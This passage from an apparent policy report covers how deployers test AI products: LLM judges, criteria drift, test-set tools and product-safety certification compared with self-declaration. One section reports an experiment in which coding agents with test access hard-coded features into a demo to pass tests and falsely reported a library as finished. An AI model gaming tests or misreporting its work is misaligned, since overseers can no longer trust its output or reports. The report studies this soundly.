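All these studies depend on people describing their own work, which they may misunderstand or describe too favourably. One Microsoft interviewee counted three layers of guardrails: the model's training, a prompt telling the model to answer politely, and a filter on inputs and outputs. Nahar and colleagues regarded only the filter as a real guardrail, but in a survey this person could have reported all three. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the code.

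The people who agree to take part may also be unrepresentative. Fewer than 3% of the Microsoft staff who were emailed responded, and some companies' policies prevented their teams from talking to Pan and colleagues. People who care about testing may be more willing to discuss it, which would make practice look better than it is, but so may people frustrated by their company's testing, which would make it look worse.

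The answers also do not show which methods work. For each technique that Microsoft staff rated, fewer than 4% said they had tried it and not found it useful, but Nahar and colleagues did not test how well the techniques worked. Someone whose test passes a faulty system will often be unaware of the mistake, and may even recommend the test because it causes little trouble. Researchers have to try a test on a system whose faults they already know to find out how many it misses.

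## Experiments on writing tests and grading answers

Researchers can measure how well a testing method works by giving people a flawed model and counting the faults they find, or by giving a grader answers that people have already marked and comparing the two sets of marks. Most of these experiments concern ordinary mistakes, such as misread sentences. None measures whether better tests protected anyone once a product was in use.

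### Lists of capabilities and suggested tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing software that processes language. CheckList gives testers a list of capabilities to check, such as handling negation, typos and changes of name. Its templates turn one pattern, such as "I am a [group] [noun]", into many sentences.

In the main experiment, 18 people with some experience of language technology had two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the templates.

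| Average per person | Unaided | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. The templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, which could easily be chance with six people in each group. A deployer can easily make a similar list of what could go wrong before anyone writes a test message. Participants rated the bugs themselves, but a newcomer's ratings gave nearly the same totals. The bugs were misjudged pairs of questions, so the result is weak evidence that a list would help people find dangerous advice or leaks of personal data.

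CheckList also helped a Microsoft team that sold a sentiment model, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The team already had its own benchmarks and had fixed many bugs that customers reported, but it found many new ones in a CheckList session of about five hours. There was no comparison group, and CheckList's inventors were there to help, so some of the bugs might have turned up in any five-hour session with outside experts.

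*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presented AdaTest, which uses a language model to suggest tests. The software runs the suggested tests on the system under test and shows the user the most likely failures first. The user keeps the valid tests, and the language model uses them as examples for its next suggestions. Ten experts tried AdaTest and CheckList on a commercial sentiment model and on GPT-2, an early text generator, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

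Some of those failures were in topics that CheckList had already covered. In earlier CheckList tests, the same sentiment model had failed 4% of cases on a test that included clearly positive sentences and 0% on a test of negated positive ones. With AdaTest, participants found many failures in both topics. For example, the model labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. Microsoft may have changed the model between the two sets of tests, but more likely the earlier tests, though orderly, missed these failures because they didn't vary the sentences enough.

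Ribeiro and Lundberg also recruited 24 people with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative, to write inoffensive political comments that an automatic filter would wrongly mark as toxic. Participants found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as without it. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain some of the gain, though Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most.

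A side result matters more for deployers. Participants wrote some comments from their own political viewpoint and others while pretending to hold the opposite one. Other people who held the relevant views then judged whether they might post such comments themselves, and they accepted the pretended comments only half as often as the sincere ones. An insurer's fluent, well-informed staff may be just as bad at imitating customers who struggle with English, which is another reason to take test messages from real conversations.

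### Newer tools for building test sets

A follow-up, *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), reports that people using an extended version of AdaTest found failures across 26 topics. This is a good result, but the number of failures found doesn't show how many remain.

In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) measured coverage more directly. Sixteen South Korean university students wrote prompts telling a model which comments to remove from a campus forum or a restaurant review site. Each student spent up to ten minutes with an ordinary prompt editor and up to ten with a tool that proposed hard cases, had the student explain why a wrong answer was wrong, and suggested changes to the prompt.

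With the tool, the average test set grew from 7.9 cases to 14.2, but its coverage of 24 categories of comment rose only modestly, from 49% to 58%. The finished prompts also matched the students' own judgements of 20 real comments better, with an average F1 score of 0.69 instead of 0.56. But the tool helped students write the prompts as well as the tests, so the better match may not be due to the tests. The students also judged the 20 comments after writing their prompts, and the exercise may have changed their views.

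The largest recent experiment is closer to a commercial safety test. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to look for harmful or misleading behaviour in shopping assistants, with and without help from AI agents. The agents' help raised the average success rate of people's attacks from 4.0% to 14.2% and broadened what each person tried, although the suggestions could also narrow a person's later attempts.

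An agent also assessed whether each reply was a failure, and another drafted the report. People often accepted the assessments and the draft with few changes. A company that counts these results as human-reviewed may have less human review than it thinks. In later interviews, four responsible AI practitioners wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. They also wanted evaluations of the agents that helped with the audit.

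### Checking the grader against its author

Suppose the insurer has a good set of messages and an LLM judge to mark the replies. It still needs to know whether the judge marks them as the insurer's own staff would. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen for this problem. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the application's prompt and proposes criteria, for example about length or tone. The developer edits them, deletes some or adds others.
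2. GPT-4 writes several versions of a check for each criterion. A check is either a short program or a set of instructions for an LLM judge, and it returns a pass or a fail.
3. While the tool runs these checks on the application's outputs, the developer marks some of the outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, the tool selects the version that agrees best with the developer's marks.
5. The tool reports how well the selected checks agree with the marks. The developer can then run them on outputs that nobody has graded.

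Agreement depends on the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, c, and the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail, f. EvalGen combines them as 2c(1 − f)/(c + 1 − f), which has the same form as the F1 score. A check that fails everything catches every bad output but scores zero, because it also fails every good one.

To test EvalGen, two of the researchers graded every output from two applications. One application extracted information from 84 transcripts of calls between doctors and patients, and was supposed to leave out personal details. EvalGen's checks caught a third of its 27 bad outputs, so the other 18 would have passed. The second application wrote 100 product descriptions, of which 49 were bad. The checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions but also rejected 39% of the good ones.

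Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a tool that chooses criteria without human input. SPADE did as well as EvalGen on the medical transcripts. On the product descriptions, it caught only 49% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed good ones at the same rate as EvalGen. Having people help choose the criteria improved results in one of the two applications.

These figures come from old models, and current judges may well do better. But a deployer can do the same calculation for any judge. For example, the insurer could grade 100 replies by hand and count how many of the bad ones its judge passes. If the judge passes two out of three bad replies, a score of 60 out of 60 is very weak evidence that the replies were good.

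### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The application they tested picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. When asked afterwards whether the checks matched their grades, the participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

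One reason for the low scores was criteria drift. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Some wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. For example, two participants had required every name the application picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing how often it broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

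People who wrote the same criterion could mean different things by it. All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant that the application should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and so matched only the second participant's grades. Another participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, which made the grades a less accurate record of what the participant thought.

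Drift is a serious problem for anyone who fixes criteria in advance, as IMDA recommends for thresholds and the AI Act will require for high-risk systems. The insurer might decide before testing that a good reply must be accurate, polite and under 100 words. After reading 30 replies, its staff may notice that the chatbot often tells customers to call a phone line that is closed at weekends, which none of the criteria covers. If the insurer sticks to its plan, it will pass replies that its staff now consider bad.

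But if the insurer may revise its criteria after seeing the replies, it can also turn failures into passes. Suppose the original rule requires every reply to mention all the exclusions in the policy, and the chatbot usually leaves one out. The insurer could change the rule to "the main exclusions", as the two participants did with proper nouns. Even the insurer's own staff may not be sure whether this is a sensible correction or an excuse.

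A reasonable compromise is to let the criteria change while grading one batch of replies, then freeze them and grade a fresh batch. The insurer should keep the old versions and report how the score would have changed under each. It could also let staff add or tighten a criterion at any time but require someone outside the team to approve a looser one. Even so, Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, because new outputs keep raising new questions.

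The study was small, and extracting names from tweets is not a safety test. Still, the same thing could happen wherever people judge open-ended text. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers in two rounds also disagreed and drifted in their judgments. They liked long answers with many references even when the quality was doubtful.

Software can make some of the drift happen before grading starts. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a method that compares several attempts at the same task and turns the differences between them into criteria. The method was tested on spreadsheets with known correct answers, so false passes could be counted. An insurer can't count them this way when testing whether replies are considerate, because it has no answer key for that.

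### Agreement is weak evidence that a judge works

Companies often justify an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) notes that a judge can agree with a person even when the rubric, the written grading instructions, doesn't settle the question. Suppose the insurer's rubric rewards both safety and brevity, and one reply includes a long warning while the other is short. If the judge and a staff member both prefer the short one, they agree, but the rubric doesn't rank brevity above safety, so the insurer has made a decision about safety without writing it down.

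A judge's verdicts may also depend little on the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of the grading criteria while leaving the conversations and replies unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time. The judge did so in only 16.8% of cases with replies from one model and 32.2% with replies from another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but it is unlikely that most were. The insurer could run this check on its own judge in an hour.

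Asking a model to write the rubric can make grading less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%. Developers using EvalGen, by contrast, could delete the model's bad suggestions.

Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, distinguishes a judge's reliability (whether its verdicts are consistent) from its validity (whether they are correct). A high agreement score can make the two hard to tell apart. For example, a judge that approves every reply is perfectly reliable but useless for finding violations.

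Dussert tested four small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) as judges on 49 example conversations about transparency, human oversight, data privacy, manipulation and prompt injection. Each conversation came with four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply stated its limitations, and the expected answers. Averaged over three question orders, the judges' answers matched the expected ones between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

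Mistral 7B was the worst judge, with verdicts barely better than guesses, but it was also one of the most consistent. On a separate set of prompts, its explanations clearly supported its scores 92.7% of the time, and changing the order of the questions never changed its overall result. Dussert calls it "eloquent but wrong", and a compliance officer who read its explanations might find them convincing. Phi-4-mini was the best judge overall, but its agreement on data privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5% when the same four questions came in a different order. In earlier trials, some judges described a violation correctly in their explanation and then marked the reply as compliant.

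These results don't carry over to large commercial judges. Dussert estimates a margin of error of 15 to 30 points for each criterion, and experts have yet to check the expected answers. The paper recommends using a different judge for each criterion, which raised agreement from 69.1% to 72.6%. But Dussert used the same 49 examples to choose the best judge for each criterion and to score the combination, so the combination was bound to do at least as well as the best single judge. This is a small case of choosing a measure after seeing the results, and new examples would give a fairer test.

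### Models that check the test cases

A company may also use a language model to check the quality of its test cases. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) studied this with grammar tests. Each item is a pair of sentences, one meant to sound right and the other wrong. An item's label is bad if native speakers don't prefer the sentence that the test's author meant to sound right.

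The experiment used 348 pairs of English sentences, each judged by about 20 people. In 19 pairs the label was bad, meaning that at most half of the people chose the intended sentence. Three recent models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, also chose between the sentences. The models agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9–20% of the bad labels, while a single person found 47%.

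Both results are possible because about 95% of the labels were good. A validator that accepted every label would score about 95% and find no bad ones. Likewise, if most of the chatbot's replies are fine, the insurer's judge could have high overall agreement and still miss nearly all the bad replies. The insurer should therefore measure the judge's performance on bad replies separately.

Tang and Qu's planned comparison between the best validator and a panel of three people was inconclusive because the set had only 19 bad labels. On a larger set in Quebec French, the models found 38–46% of bad labels, close to the 50% that one person found. When asked to rate each sentence separately, the models caught more bad labels in both languages but also rejected many good pairs.

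Tang and Qu's other finding is more worrying for anyone who uses one language model to test another. Most people supported some pairs that the main validator, a language model, rejected. Ten other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on these pairs than on the ones the validator accepted. Deleting everything the validator rejected raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random made no difference. A repeat in Dutch, with the methods fixed beforehand, found a gap of 13.4 points.

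The validator was therefore removing valid questions that other models tended to get wrong. An insurer could do the same by accident. If it asks an LLM to remove unclear test messages, the LLM may reject "pipe burst kitchen gone am i covered", which is the sort of message the chatbot might misread. The score would rise, and everyone involved could believe the test had improved. Nobody has shown this effect for customer service or safety tests, and grammar may be an unusual case. A deployer can still guard against it by having a person review every deleted case.

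### Questions that a careful tester should answer

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. They cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge itself. Several bear directly on the problems above:

- What do the criteria miss?
- Did the test set include hard cases?
- Which models, prompts and settings did you try, and did you report the results?
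- Did you change the criteria after tuning the judge?
- What made you stop tuning?

A regulator would learn a lot from honest answers to the last two questions. For example, "We changed the judge's instructions four times and stopped when 57 replies passed" would be more informative than the score of 57 alone. The cards also include a question about what harm an incorrect result could cause.

Chehbouni and colleagues drew the questions from a review of earlier research, so the cards are sensible advice but not evidence that filling them in improves a test. The company being tested also writes the answers. A careless team could write only "edge cases included", and a dishonest one could leave out its failed attempts.

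### When a coding agent can run the tests

A fair test with an accurate grader can still mislead if the product was built to pass it. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this in *Building to the Test*, using GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. They gave the agent a working data table for web pages and asked it to rebuild the table in a different programming framework as a library, meaning code that other programmers can reuse in their own products.

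A suite of 222 automated tests checked behaviour such as sorting rows and resizing columns. The tests needed a page to click on, so they ran on a small demo that was supposed to use the library. The agent never saw the test code, but in some runs it could run the tests and see each one's name and whether it passed. A correct library with a simple demo would pass all 222, so the tests didn't reward wrong behaviour.

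Ma and colleagues also checked something that the score didn't measure, which was whether the demo really used the library. They looked at four functions: selecting, sorting, resizing and moving around the table. Each model did three runs under each of three conditions:

| Access to the tests | Claude: tests passed | Claude: runs bypassing the library | GPT: tests passed | GPT: runs bypassing the library |
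|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165–189 | 0 of 3 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with a warning that passing isn't the goal | 222 | 0 of 3 | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, with looser instructions | 222 | 2 of 3 | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. With access, every run passed 221 or 222 tests except one GPT run, which never used the tests and scored 161. But in seven of the 11 runs that did use them, the agent had put at least one of the four functions directly into the demo, and the library's own version was missing or unused. One GPT run passed 221 tests without producing a library at all, yet the agent's final message described the components as finished.

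To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude run where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

A deployer could get a false pass this way without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose the insurer asks a coding agent for an identity check that its chatbot and its email assistant can share, and lets the agent run a set of tests on the chatbot. The agent writes the check directly into the chatbot, sees every test pass, and reports that the shared check is ready. The email assistant still has no identity check. The insurer wrote fair tests and reported the score accurately, but the tests covered only the chatbot.

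The experiment covers one programming task, 18 runs and two models that their makers have since replaced. Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. A missing library makes the product faulty but does not harm the public. However, the agents bypassed the library even though they had been told to build reusable parts rather than a one-off demo, so a clear request may not be enough to prevent the problem.

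Retraining a model on its failures can have a similar effect. Ribeiro and Lundberg found that a sentiment model wrongly labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. Training it on the failed cases corrected this, but the model then often labelled strong opinions about immigration as neutral too. It would have looked fully repaired on the original tests, but a new round of testing revealed the fault, and further training fixed it.

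Coding agents can still benefit from access to developers' tests, so these findings don't mean that developers should withhold them. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the agents that couldn't run the tests left between 33 and 74 behaviours missing or wrong. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives further evidence of this benefit. When researchers ran security tests on a model's code and showed the model the failures, it often produced a new version that also passed hidden tests of both function and security. They recorded 80 such repairs in one set-up and 18 in another.

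The insurer can therefore let an agent use one set of tests during development, as long as the insurer holds back other cases for the final test. Somebody should also check that the agent built what the insurer asked for, for example by disabling components, as Ma and colleagues did.

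## Checks on products sold under a manufacturer's own declaration

A product safety authority can buy a hairdryer and send it to a laboratory to test whether the manufacturer's declaration was true. These checks leave little doubt that manufacturers often declare goods acceptable when they are not. They are much weaker evidence that outside certification would have prevented this, because they rarely compare certified and self-declared products of the same kind. There is no comparable record of checks on deployers' AI tests yet.

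### How a gas-powered alarm clock got an energy-saving label

Energy Star is a voluntary US label for products that use less energy than similar ones. In 2009, most manufacturers could get it by submitting a form with their own figures. The label was valuable to manufacturers because government agencies generally had to buy labelled products or other products officially designated as efficient, and states had nearly $300 million to spend on rebates for labelled appliances.

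The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested whether Energy Star would certify products that didn't exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented four manufacturers, using only websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, without a phone call or a visit. The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products with figures that met the criteria. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

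One of the 15 was an alarm clock that ran on petrol. According to the form, it was 18 inches high, 15 wide and 10 deep, and was "surprisingly quiet". The investigators submitted the form through an online tool, meant to cut administrative costs, that checked the energy figures automatically. A person reviewed a submission only if its figures were unusual. The clock's figures were plausible, so officials thought that probably nobody had read the description. A regulator that asked deployers to enter only a score and a pass mark could make the same mistake.

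Unusual figures didn't always lead to a proper check either. A fictitious dehumidifier was supposedly 20% more efficient than the best similar product on Energy Star's list. Energy Star asked the company whether the figure was right and approved the product after the company confirmed it by email.

Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. The fake company claimed that a designated testing institute had tested its ventilating fan. Officials checked with the institute, found that it had not, and rejected the fan. They also rejected a light bulb that lacked certification from an accredited laboratory. For an air cleaner, the company left the safety file number blank, but officials approved the product after the company said by email that it met the standard. The company never got an answer about the fourth product, a string of decorative lights submitted with results from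 an invented laboratory.

Energy Star rejected two of the four fake products that needed outside verification and none of the 16 that didn't. The numbers are small, but the reason for the difference is clear. When outside verification was required, officials stopped fake products if they insisted on evidence from the tester, but let them through if they accepted the company's word that the evidence existed.

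GAO's investigation shows that a fraudulent company could easily get the Energy Star label, but not how many real companies had done so. Real manufacturers have reputations to protect and rivals who may test their products. Officials said Energy Star also tested some products already on sale, but GAO didn't evaluate that testing. Competitors' complaints had led to a 2008 agreement with LG about how to test some of its refrigerators, and the government later ordered LG to remove the label from some models. Officials also hoped the threat of prosecution would discourage false claims, but the forms that warned of prosecution cited the wrong part of US law, and such threats work only if detection is likely enough.

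### Energy Star after the change to outside certification

In September 2009, before the investigation ended, the two agencies that ran Energy Star, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy, had agreed to tighten testing. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) describes the new system, which began on 1 January 2011. A laboratory recognised by the EPA had to test each new product, and a recognised certification body had to confirm that the product met the requirements. About 10,000 new products had gone through this process by May. Some manufacturers said they might reduce their participation because of the cost.

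The agencies also planned many more checks on products already on sale. The EPA had tested no labelled products between 1992 and 2001, and only 244 models between 2002 and 2009, when more than 40,000 had the label. Under the new rules, certification bodies would retest a share of the models they had certified each year. They had to pick at least half of these at random, and the manufacturer could not choose the unit tested.

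Failure rates would show whether the change worked, but they are hard to find. GAO's September 2011 report gives the number of models the EPA tested before the change but not the number that failed, and it came out before the new checks started.

Even with both failure rates, a simple comparison could mislead. The earlier tests concentrated on products with high sales, such as televisions and computers, while at least half of the later sample was random. The EPA was also making the requirements stricter. It estimated that more than 87% of standard dishwashers would meet the 2008 specification but only 21% would meet the 2012 one. The stricter specification could therefore explain a rise in failures among labelled dishwashers after 2011. The certification bodies would also be checking their own earlier decisions, which might make them reluctant to find failures.

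### Electrical goods from European shops

The most striking figures on self-declaration in Europe come from a study by the TIC Council, the trade association for companies that test, inspect and certify products. Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023) and Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) describe the study, and both companies sell certification.

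In 2022, the council's members bought 120 electrical products in seven EU countries, including hairdryers, irons, toasters, fans, lamps and battery chargers. All had the CE marking, which is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product complies, but no sign of a third-party assessment. A laboratory with no ties to the council tested them against the safety clauses of harmonised standards. It found that 85 (71%) did not comply and that 28 (23%) had faults dangerous enough to cause injury or damage property.

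The council's members sell outside assessments, which these products had not had, so they benefit from a bad result. The result may still be correct, and anyone could repeat the tests because the standards are published. But the members also chose the products. Nemko calls the selection random, while the Intertek employee who wrote its account bought 20 of the products himself in four shops around northern Stockholm. People who pick goods off a shelf may unintentionally favour ones that look cheap or badly made.

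The study had no certified products for comparison, so it can't show how much certification would have helped. Certification would look like a poor use of money if 65% of certified products from the same shops had failed the same tests, but the case for it would be strong if 10% had failed. Nemko mentions similar studies between 2012 and 2017, "including" tests of goods without a certification mark, which may mean that the council also tested certified goods. But neither Nemko nor Intertek gives results for certified goods, nor does BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU*, another short summary of the research.

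The reported increase in failures over time is also uncertain. Intertek's headline refers to a 15% increase in unsafe products, but in the text, all failures rose by 15 percentage points and dangerous failures by six, from 17% to 23%. If the sample of 120 were random, a result of 23% would be consistent with a true rate of about 16% to 31%, so the increase in dangerous failures could be due to chance.

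*Product Safety* (2023), a study by the UK government's Office for Product Safety and Standards, gives some independent support for the high failure rates. The office, which regulates most consumer goods in the UK, had laboratories test 700 popular products from shops and websites, ranging from dolls to kettles. Of these, 360 (51%) complied fully and 81 (12%) had faults that could cause harm. Among the worst were 18 of the 50 phone chargers, which broke open when dropped and exposed live parts. Seven of the 50 kettles leaked hot water through the lid.

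Many of the other failures concerned labels, such as a missing warning or address, so the share of products that failed to comply (49%) is a very different measure from the share that could cause harm (12%). OPSS warns that its figures can't be used as a national rate because it chose popular products. OPSS also didn't separate self-declared goods from goods that an outside body had assessed.

### Chargers with genuine, false and missing certification marks

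In Canada, all electrical products that plug into an outlet need certification from an accredited body. The most favourable Canadian result comes from Health Canada's *Compliance Verification Project 2021-2022*, in which inspectors examined 50 extension cords and power bars and found only one non-compliant. That power strip had a Canadian certification mark although its certification covered only the United States. The inspectors checked certification documents, not electrical safety, so a cord could pass and still overheat. This 2% therefore can't serve as the missing comparison for the TIC Council's 71%.

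A laboratory test of phone chargers is more useful. For Health Canada's *Archived Cyclical Enforcement Project 2019-2020*, inspectors collected 56 USB chargers, and a laboratory tested their electric strength, meaning how well the insulation withstands a high voltage. Inspectors also asked the certification bodies whether they had authorised the marks on the chargers. Counting the individual results gives this breakdown:

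| Certification mark | Chargers | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised mark, no problem reported with it | 21 | 1 (5%) |
| Recognised mark that the certification body had not authorised | 23 | 5 (22%) |
| No recognised mark | 12 | 4 (33%) |

This comes closest to a fair comparison among these checks, because one agency ran the same test on the same kind of product in the same year. The result is consistent with certified chargers being safer, but the groups are small, and inspectors chose products that looked likely to break the rules.

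The table may also exaggerate the benefit of certification, because it compares companies that followed a certification rule with companies that broke it. Uncertified chargers are illegal in Canada, so a company that sells them may ignore other rules too. A European manufacturer that lawfully declares its own product compliant may be more careful.

More than half of the 44 marks were unauthorised. Some were probably paperwork problems, since several companies corrected the certification and continued selling later batches. But a shopper can't tell by looking whether a mark is authorised. As with Energy Star's air cleaner, a claim of outside approval is weak evidence until someone checks it with the outside body.

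Other checks on chargers show how much the result depends on which products and tests are chosen. In Health Canada's *Archived Consumer Product Enforcement Summary Report*, which covers 2017–2018, 40 of 67 chargers without a recognised mark (60%) failed the electric strength test. In the later project, four of 12 did. The market may have improved in two years, or inspectors may have found worse chargers the first time.

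Health Canada's *Consensus paper*, written with the US and Mexican consumer agencies, reports that every uncertified USB charger examined failed several tests. Chargers with only a CE mark did as badly as those with no mark. However, the agencies had concentrated on uncertified chargers because reports of burns, fires and shocks more often involved them. The agencies also ran many more tests than the other two projects.

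### Higher-risk equipment in Australia

The Electrical Equipment Safety System (EESS) in Australia and New Zealand divides household equipment by risk. According to the *EESS Guide* from ERAC, the region's council of electrical safety regulators, Level 3 equipment needs certification, Level 2 equipment needs a folder of compliance evidence kept by the supplier, and Level 1 equipment needs only a declaration. Suppliers may test Level 1 and Level 2 equipment in their own facilities, although EESS's *Testing and Testing Laboratories* recommends an accredited tester.

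Atkins (2022) reports the scheme's checks on 96 Level 3 models between July 2019 and June 2020. Results varied greatly by type. All ten ceiling fans passed, as did all 20 wall switches and mechanical switches. All three isolators (switches that disconnect a circuit) failed, but only because of their markings or instructions. Of the 22 LED lamps, 11 failed tests such as those for insulation or temperature. Adding up the types gives a pass rate of roughly 70%, and no model had a fault in the most severe category.

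The difference between the failure rates of 71% and about 30% is an unreliable measure of certification's effect, because seven of the 11 lamps that failed were not registered with the scheme. Their suppliers had apparently skipped the official procedure. Those failures show that some suppliers avoid the rules, but they are weak evidence of how well certifiers assess the products they see. Atkins doesn't give the number of unregistered lamps that passed, so we can't calculate a separate failure rate for registered ones.

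### Why a higher failure rate may not mean worse products

Inspectors with limited money look where they expect to find problems. The Australian regulators choose which equipment to check based on records of accidents, recalls and earlier test failures, and on how serious a failure would be. This works well for removing dangerous products from sale but gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

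Suppose one in five chargers on sale looks suspicious, perhaps because it has no brand name. If 20% of the suspicious chargers are faulty and 1.25% of the others are, then 5% of all chargers are faulty. Inspectors who choose at random will find a failure rate of about 5%, while those who test only suspicious chargers will find about 20%. The measured failure rate therefore rises as inspectors get better at spotting bad products, even if the market stays the same.

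The checks also differ in what they count as a failure:

| Check | How buyers or inspectors chose products | What they checked | Did not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared electrical goods, EU, 2022 | Certification companies bought them in shops | Safety clauses | 85 of 120 (71%) |
| Popular consumer goods, UK, 2021–2022 | Mostly best sellers | Safety and labelling | 340 of 700 (49%) |
| Chargers without a recognised mark, Canada, 2017–2018 | Likely offenders | One electrical test | 40 of 67 (60%) |
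| Extension cords and power bars, Canada, 2021–2022 | Likely offenders | Certification documents | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Level 3 equipment, Australia and New Zealand, 2019–2020 | High-risk types | Selected safety clauses | About 30% of 96 |

Failure rates can be much lower in energy-efficiency checks. The GEMS Regulator's *GEMS Compliance* (2025) reports that 62 of 64 models passed Australian checks in 2022–2023. These checks tested energy use, so the results don't show that Australian fridges and televisions are safer than Australian lamps.

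Recent European Union checks found very high failure rates. The European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) reports that 54 of 74 barbecues, stoves and camping cookers (73%) failed, although 23 of the failures were mainly about documents or markings and most of the 54 were low risk. The Commission's *EU testing of child car seats reveals multiple failures* (2026) reports that seven of nine seats failed crash tests. Neither article states who had assessed the products before sale, so the failures cannot be attributed to self-declaration or to outside assessors on this evidence alone.

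A fair comparison would use the same type of product, shops, selection rule and tests, and would record who had assessed each item before sale. Even then, careful manufacturers might be more likely to pay for voluntary certification, which would make it look more effective than it is. An authority could avoid this bias by paying to certify products from a random group of manufacturers, then testing every manufacturer's products a year later. The same design would work for AI applications and would give much better evidence than comparing the failures of companies that hired an auditor with those of companies that didn't.

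### Self-declaration and trade

There is some evidence that the savings from self-declaration are large enough to affect trade. *Technical Barriers to Trade*, an OECD policy paper, studied what happened when the European Union introduced self-declaration for some medical devices, telecommunications equipment and machinery. It used a gravity model, which predicts trade between countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. Researchers can then estimate whether a rule change raised trade above the predicted level.

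Trade within the EU and imports from other OECD countries rose for low-risk medical devices and for radio and telecommunications equipment, but the results for machinery were ambiguous. In all three sectors, exports to the EU from the developing countries in the sample rose the most. The effect also seemed to depend on the previous rules, which makes sense because dropping an expensive certification requirement saves more than dropping a cheap one.

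The extra imports benefit buyers, who get more choice, and small manufacturers in poorer countries, who can enter a market that certification costs had kept them out of. But the study measured trade and not safety, so it can't show whether the extra imports were safe. More imports from distant suppliers also give authorities more to check, and a company abroad may be hard to hold responsible for a faulty product. The savings from self-declaration could partly pay for the extra checks, but only if someone collects the money.

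### When self-declaration is supposed to work

Advice on self-declaration usually assumes that other protections are in place. *Conformity Assessment Supports Compliance at Market Entry*, guidance from the appliance-efficiency organisation CLASP, recommends self-declaration where the risk of non-compliance is low and market surveillance has enough money and staff. It recommends outside testing and certification where the risk is high or surveillance is weak. CLASP also claims that outside assessment typically leads to much higher compliance, but gives no figures.

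"Low risk" can mean two things here. CLASP considers how likely a product is to break the rules, while Carnahan and Phelps, in their NIST primer, consider how much damage a faulty product would do. A phone charger can be high risk in both senses. A custom eval for a tool that tidies up code might be low risk in the second sense, because engineers can catch most mistakes, but an eval for a chatbot that suicidal customers may use is not. Nobody can say that companies are unlikely to break the rules until somebody outside them has tested a decent sample of their applications.

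Self-declaration also needs a clear standard. OPSS had no product standard to test make-up and hair dye against, so it chose three types of restricted chemical to test for in each product and checked the labels. This was sensible but left many ingredients untested. An outsider checking the insurer's chatbot would have to design the whole test, and if the chatbot did badly, the insurer could reasonably reply that its own test was different.

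Suppliers must also be easy to find. The Australian scheme has a public database of suppliers and registered equipment, which EESS invites shops and consumers to search before they buy. The insurer is easier to find than many sellers of chargers, because its name is on the website and customers know where to complain. Some of those sellers leave the manufacturer's address off the product. Tracing the cause of a fault is harder, though, because the provider may have changed the model since the insurer tested it, while a charger stays as the manufacturer made it.

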